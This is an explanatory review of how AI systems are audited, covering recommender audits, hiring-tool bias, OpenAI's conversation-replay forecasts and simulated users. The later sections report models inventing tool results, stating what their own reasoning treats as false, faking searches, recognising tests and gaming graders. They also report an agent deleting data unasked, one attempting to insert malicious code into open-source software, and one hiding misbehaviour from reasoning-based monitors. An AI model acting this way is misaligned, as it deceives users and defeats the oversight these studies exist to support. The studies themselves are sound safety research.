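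A recommender system, which chooses the videos or posts that people see, is harder to audit because its choices depend on what the user has already watched. Auditors therefore create automated accounts, known as sock puppets, that behave like users and record what the platform shows them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan using browsers programmed to search, watch videos and follow recommendations with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. It used each account only once, so that one run could not affect the next. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left- or right-leaning channels, then checked whether the videos TikTok recommended to each account matched its political leaning.

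That check is worthwhile because a platform may treat an automated account differently from a person. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found considerably different results. Data from TikTok suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows.

Even an account that faithfully imitates a real person doesn't show what that person would have watched without recommendations, which is the most important comparison. If an account follows every recommendation and ends up watching extreme political videos, the recommendations led it there, but a real person might have found just as many without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by using the viewing histories of real people, drawn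 from a panel of 87,988 Americans.

The audit used 125 people's YouTube viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The difference between what the first account watched and what each of the others watched is an estimate of how far the person's own choices departed from the recommender's.

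On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

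The result counts against the claim that YouTube's recommender was pushing users towards extremism at the time. It doesn't rule this out for earlier versions, since YouTube had changed the algorithm in 2019 and nobody outside the company can recreate the old one. The accounts also packed months of viewing into two or three days. The real people had already been using YouTube, so past recommendations may have shaped the choices the study counts as their own. An automated account cannot capture this effect because its preferences are fixed.

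*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a similar finding from a 2024 audit of Twitter. Automated accounts that ignored the platform's suggestions of whom to follow ended up in more uniform networks than accounts that accepted them. In both cases, auditors without a comparison account could have blamed the algorithm for something that would have happened anyway. All of these audits examined systems already in use, but a platform could run the same comparison on a new recommender before launch, and it would have far better records of its users than any outsider has.

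### From an audited gap to a social effect

If people in group B send a million applications a year through the invented screening tool with a gap of 1.5 percentage points, 15,000 fewer of them pass than would have under the other group's names. The effect on people's lives depends on facts the audit doesn't measure.

The effect of a hiring tool's bias depends partly on how its output turns into a decision. An employer with many interview slots may still see everyone the tool scored slightly too low, while an employer with only a few will not. Researchers can simulate this step. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), for example, examines whether a model prefers résumé summaries that it wrote itself. The researchers simulated five human-written résumés and five versions with the model's own summaries competing for four places. Without bias, two of each should get through on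 average.

The number of rejections also depends on whether people overrule the tool. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists fairer to both sexes than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. If recruiters reversed a quarter of the 15,000 rejections, 11,250 would remain. But with thousands of applications for each job, recruiters may never read the ones the tool rejected.

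Who receives the rejections also matters. The same 15,000 rejections could fall once each on 15,000 people, most of whom can try elsewhere, or ten times each on 1,500 people, some of whom may not find work at all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down because of a mental health condition. Such cases are possible because a few vendors serve so many employers. In May 2023, over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

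That figure comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from another vendor, pymetrics. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics screened about 4 million applications for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job recommended or rejected them based on how they played. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications.

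If every job rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. The comparison is rough because some jobs were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that and still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all of them.

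The researchers then had pymetrics score a sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results passed at least 52 models. But people apply for only a few jobs. An applicant would need to try about 25 jobs of the kind that similar people applied for to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

It is less clear how much of this the shared vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues compared the records with a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who used entirely separate methods would probably reject some of the same people.

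The pymetrics records also offer a rare check on testing before release. American regulators may investigate a hiring process if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. When all jobs were combined, pymetrics comfortably met this standard, with pass rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants. But when each job was assessed separately, about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law does not address the difference between combined and job-by-job calculations.

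Yet pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model it builds, and a study it funded had confirmed that seven models were trained with a constraint against unequal results. The applicants may have differed from the people whose data the company had used. A paired audit would not have caught the problem either, because the models scored how people played games, so there was no name to change.

Finally, the tool's effect depends on what it replaces, and economists have already measured human employers with the same method. Gao and colleagues put the gap in the large field experiment at 1.6 points in favour of White names within the same employer. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 2.1 points, so by that standard it would have made matters slightly worse for Black applicants. Several of its successors would have reversed the gap, at the expense of White applicants. The comparison is imperfect, since a model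 that answers "yes" or "no" to a simple profile is not doing a recruiter's whole job, but most other social harms have no such baseline.

### What auditors can see

A paired audit only requires entering inputs and reading outputs, which anyone who can use the system can do without seeing how it works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Grey-box access covers only part of the internals. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and details of how customers use the system.

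Some researchers argue that black-box tests can mislead because auditors can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A model's explanation of its own decision may also be worthless. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them.

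In the four models with public weights, the researchers could also record the internal activity that texts about different groups produced, and find the directions in which it differed by race and sex. They then adjusted the models so that the activity for every résumé sat at the midpoint between groups along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model.

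The same technique helped explain why some models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black university. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal signal for race, which suggests that it did not come only from the university's reputation. Comparing inputs and outputs could not have separated the effects of race and reputation so directly.

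Outsiders seldom get this much access to commercial systems. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff typically have full access, trusted third parties have partial access, and independent researchers can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Companies have reason to fear leaks, but Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

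But a model's weights are probably less useful than its customers' records for estimating societal risk. The weights may explain why a tool prefers one candidate, but they don't show how many employers use it, what prompts they write or how often recruiters overrule it. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics's models without examining their inner workings. They needed four years of scores, a way to follow the same applicant from one employer to the next, and an agreement that the company could not edit or veto what they published.

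## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Auditors of hiring tools have to invent their inputs and guess how employers will word their prompts. A company that already runs a popular chatbot has a better source, its records of what people typed to the previous model. Deployment simulation uses those records to forecast how often the new model will reply badly. Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, studied the method and also checked its forecasts against what happened after release, which developers rarely do for any safety test.

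### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model. Cut each one off just after a user's message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a set of automated graders, which are themselves language models, and count the replies they flag. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
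5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the company rewrote the graders between the forecast and the check, nobody could tell whether the model had changed or only the measurement.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the versions that reason before they answer. They left out temporary chats, the Enterprise version of ChatGPT, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts don't cover, for example, a hiring tool that runs on GPT-5.4.

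The researchers compared the replay with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The other assumed that every behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Part of that gap comes from the three cases involving extremist content. No model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so they could not be used to predict a direction, and the study counted all three cases as misses. That is a real weakness of the hard prompts, but in the other ten cases the scores were much closer, with nine correct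 predictions from the replay and seven from the hard prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates (20 behaviours in each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others whichever model people use, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that the rates would not change.

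The accuracy varied a great deal from one behaviour to another. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
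| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple, which the assumption of no change missed. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, implying a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the real rate tripled.

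Calculator hacking probably hurts few people. The error on emotional dependence is more worrying, because such dependence is close to the loneliness that the Singapore delegates wanted tests to anticipate. The forecast implied that the behaviour would become slightly less common, but it became two and a half times as common. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A regulator who relied on these forecasts would need a safety margin in case bad behaviour was more common than predicted.

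Overall, the replay did not beat the assumption of no change. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends on how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true, so big misses on common behaviours worsen it the most. The bad forecast for untrue statements almost exactly cancelled the good one for tool results, and calculator hacking made the replay's average worse than that of the no-change assumption.

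Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat an assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. This comparison somewhat favours the replay, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed. Before release, nobody knows which behaviours those will be.

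Another reason for caution is that the main results use forecasts registered after GPT-5.4 was released. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

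After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found that they had made two mistakes, both of which favoured the replay. Once they corrected these, the replay's advantage over the hard prompts in forecasting rates was only just significant (p = 0.047), and they no longer call that result confirmatory. They disclose all of this in the paper, but summaries can leave some of it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, reports the replay's success in predicting the direction of change but not its failure to beat an assumption of no change.

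The search for unknown problems has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it. The researchers' automated search later found the behaviour in replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

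### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then replayed its real conversations and had it write new replies. The users' messages were the same, so any sizeable gap between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies to its own users with its replayed replies to GPT-5.2's users, a difference that had to come from the conversations.

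Differences between the simulation and the live product caused most of the worst errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.4 came out only about three months after GPT-5.2 and did much the same job, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work for a bigger change between models. They also found that rates drifted from week to week for a single model, which is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

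OpenAI now publishes some forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, predicted that the largest one, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It also predicted that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations to check the simulation, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

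However, OpenAI did not score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. It considered a fair comparison infeasible because it had changed the simulation so much, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. This is a serious gap, since a developer that improves its simulation with every release may never build a track record that others can judge. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and settings running until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

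### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort any safety test. A badly behaved model may pass, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. A model may also seem more dangerous than it is, if it acts recklessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Anthropic ran into the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved on the company's existing alignment tests. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

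Replayed conversations should make a model less likely to suspect a test, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

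| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests often came from students with homework or from users trying out its abilities. In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggested that the model was less likely to classify a conversation as a test in the replays than in real use because failing tools make that classification more likely.

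This comparison was easy for the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An unreleased model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder case, in which Astra took over coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The comparison with the original records is imperfect because they came from a mixture of models, and OpenAI found almost no difference in metagaming between real and replayed use. Still, the results show that replaying conversations doesn't eliminate test awareness in every setting.

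A model can also become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. Researchers at OpenAI tracked the o3 model during a stage of training meant only to improve its abilities, and the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

After later training, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% and misbehaviour from 95% to under 1% in one test that gave the model a reason to falsify safety logs. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. All the measurements based on a model's written reasoning can miss thoughts it doesn't write down, so they are best read as minimum figures.

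Outside testers now regularly find that models show awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI reports that Apollo therefore did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from that model's system card quoted in a forum post by Ivanov.

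Replaying past conversations has an advantage here over competing tests, but it works only for situations that people have already brought to a chatbot. To learn what a model would do in a dangerous situation that has never come up, somebody has to write the situation, and that text will again contain signs that it is a test.

### Agents and simulated tools

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chat, which requires only text. The agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, and a single task can involve hundreds of these actions. The files may have changed since the original conversation, so the same command could now give a different result. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems would also be reckless, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

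Williams and colleagues got around this by using another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote what the computer would have returned. To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some services. The simulator could also run some of the agent's commands on the copied code and return the real output.

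They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the rate was about 42%.

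A simulation can look convincing and still give a wrong forecast, so it is better to check the forecast against the new model's actual behavior. The original record is most useful when the new agent acts much as the old one did, but new failures are likely to occur when it acts differently. Some evidence on forecast accuracy exists for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation suggested that this model would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take severe unwanted actions (ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to), such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, it found an increase similar in size to the forecast.

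The forecast was that Astra would take fewer severe actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. But the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

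OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so a lack of visible reasoning is a bigger problem for detecting subtle deception than for detecting deleted files. The news publication Transformer is more worried, and argues that a model would be very hard to monitor if it recognised tests, revealed less in its reasoning and could control what it wrote there.

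Simulated tools can also make alarming results hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which language models imitated every tool and website. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. The institute could not say how much this had influenced Astra's actions.

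A replay covers one turn by the model. In early experiments with chats, Williams and colleagues found no real benefit from simulating more turns, but that may not hold for agents that work for long periods. After incidents with one such model, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and concluded that tests should match the length of the tasks agents perform in practice.

### Replays by outsiders

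OpenAI chose the 20 behaviours, set up the graders and holds the conversations, so nobody else can repeat its main study. The nearest substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

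This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined the errors more closely, using five models. They found that 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of 11 or less. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, but they were poor predictors of the behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

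Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Estimates for concealed uncertainty worsened most, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

Companies can't share their users' private chats, but public conversations make it possible to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically.

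That might mean ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts, may instead determine both rankings. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the order, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

### From bad replies to harm

OpenAI forecasts how often a model will write a bad reply in the kinds of conversation people already have. In the invented example of a chatbot that wrongly approves of stopping a prescribed drug, a replay would combine the share of people who ask with the chance of a wrong answer. If 1 in 1,000 people ask and 2% of answers are wrong, it should find two wrong approvals per 100,000 conversations. This improves on a test with made-up prompts, but the 5% chance that a wrong answer makes someone ill remains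 as uncertain as before.

A replay also can't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply, because everything they typed was a response to the old model. If a new model is warmer and people confide in it more, the old conversations will show people confiding less often than they would with the new model.

The rates also don't show how many people received the bad replies. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. Those 32 replies could have gone to 32 people who each saw one and forgot it, or to one lonely person over several weeks. The second case is probably much more dangerous, but the forecast would be the same for both.

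## Simulated users compared with real ones

A replayed conversation ends with the new model's reply. To see how it might continue, testers can have a second language model play the user. They give it a role, some facts about the person and a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes. The simulated user writes a message, the system under test answers, and the two take turns until the simulated user stops or reaches a limit. The testers then score the result.

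A developer can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone, and can test the effects of dangerous advice without hurting a real person. Simulated users might also help estimate how many people a wrong reply would make ill, which was the biggest unknown in the invented example of the chatbot and the prescribed drug. That number depends partly on how many people would follow the advice, which a developer could estimate before release if simulated patients behaved like real ones.

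### Patients and chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with real people and simulated ones. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

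The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups had help from a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
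|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Although the models almost always recognised the problem, people with chatbots chose the best course of action only about as often as the control group, which had none. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

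Much of the information the models could have provided was missing from the final answers because people left out symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. The person added symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

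People also chose badly among the suggestions they got. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. This was partly because the models' advice was inconsistent. Two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got advice to seek emergency care.

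In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient. The researchers told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it not to invent symptoms, to use lay language, and to keep its messages short. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 model-scenario pairs, or 300 in all.

The simulation gave some warning, since its average on naming conditions was closer to the human result than the models' own score was. But it was almost useless for predicting which scenarios would cause people trouble. In 26 of the 30 pairings, the simulated patients, produced by running one prompt ten times, chose the right course of action either every time or never, while real people's choices varied much more.

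If simulated scores rose point for point with human scores, a line through the results would have a slope of 1. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+, so there was essentially no relationship. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide, but even the top of GPT-4o's range is about a third.

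The human participants were also acting, using written scenarios. Someone with a real headache doesn't have to remember its details from a text and has more reason to keep asking questions, so real patients might do better than the participants did. They might also do worse because they are frightened.

### Customers and service agents

Two other studies ran τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent handles customer requests by looking up and changing records. A program then checks whether the final records are correct. Normally a language model plays the customer, but in both studies people also played the role.

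Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four of these compare how often certain features occur in simulated and real customers' messages. For each feature:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

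For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The other two scores compare how often the agent succeeded with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and how the two groups rated the service. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. The figures for people show how closely separate groups of participants matched one another.

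| Part of the index | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the service | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Much of the gap comes from style, which may not matter much for safety. The agent's success rate matters more. It completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode". The simulated customers volunteered details such as order numbers, stayed polite and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

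A single simulated customer may also represent some people better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans and 17.6 for Nigerians. It was largest, at 18.9 points, for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans.

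Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of the standard dialect and 39.4% with speakers of the other dialect. (Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.) The researchers compared both groups with the same simulated success rates, so the simulation could not have revealed that the agent served one group worse. A developer would have had to test with people from both groups, or at least build simulators that wrote like each group and check that they did.

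The score also depended on which model played the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with real customers, and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the latter. As in the medical trial, a product can fail because of what its users misunderstand or leave out, and a simulation can easily hide this.

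### Newer models and better simulators

Defenders of simulation can fairly object that the medical trial used models from 2024 and a very simple prompt. The format of a test can also change its result. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. The models scored 6.4 points better with messages written in a patient's style than with exam-style questions. But no real patients took part, so the results don't reflect what happens when people forget a symptom or ignore the advice.

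Developers can also fit simulators to real behaviour. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated patients whose first message gives minimal, partial or full information, with probabilities based on 10,965 real health conversations. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) makes its simulated patients vague about details such as where a pain is and when it began, and clinicians found them more realistic than an earlier version. Both changes address one of the main faults that Bean and colleagues found. However, a simulated patient who seems realistic to a clinician may still not predict well what people will do with a chatbot's advice. A better check would be to repeat the medical trial with current models and see whether the new simulators predict which scenarios people get wrong.

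Newer simulators still behave quite differently from people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 of them with real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They gave each simulator the real users' goals from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described each user's behavior, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 types. They then measured how much the mix of types differed between real and simulated users, with zero meaning no difference.

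Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The closest on writing, UserLM-8b, differed by 0.411, even though its developers had trained it on WildChat. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap only to 0.226. On coding, Gemini tended not to reproduce real users' curt, businesslike messages, and it added greetings and thanks. Part of the gap may exist because the simulators talked to a newer assistant than the real users did.

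Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at imitating a user. In a preliminary experiment, Mehri and colleagues found that a small model was closer to real users before that training than after it. This would explain why prompting models to act more like users has had limited success. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, its score on their index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because, although some behaviours moved closer to people's, others moved further away.

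Training simulators on real conversations looks more promising, but the results are hard to interpret. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites research in which such simulators made assistants look substantially worse, and concludes that they expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with specially trained simulators, but attribute them to the simulators' failure to follow the tasks. One of these simulators, humanlm-opinion, nearly matched the best simulator in the coding comparison by Mehri and colleagues, yet scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index. Apparently, a simulator can resemble real users in conversation and still be bad at playing a customer with a particular problem.

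The measures themselves need testing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. They checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three earlier sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults, and the set based on the customer-service index detected none. Some combined scores rose when the simulated users accepted broken work.

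A new set of measures from the same researchers detected all ten, although they designed it after seeing what the other measures had missed. They used it to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. One simulator best reproduced a reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like the users. Developers might therefore need one simulator to choose between two products and another to predict how people will react to either product.

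### Harms that depend on how people react

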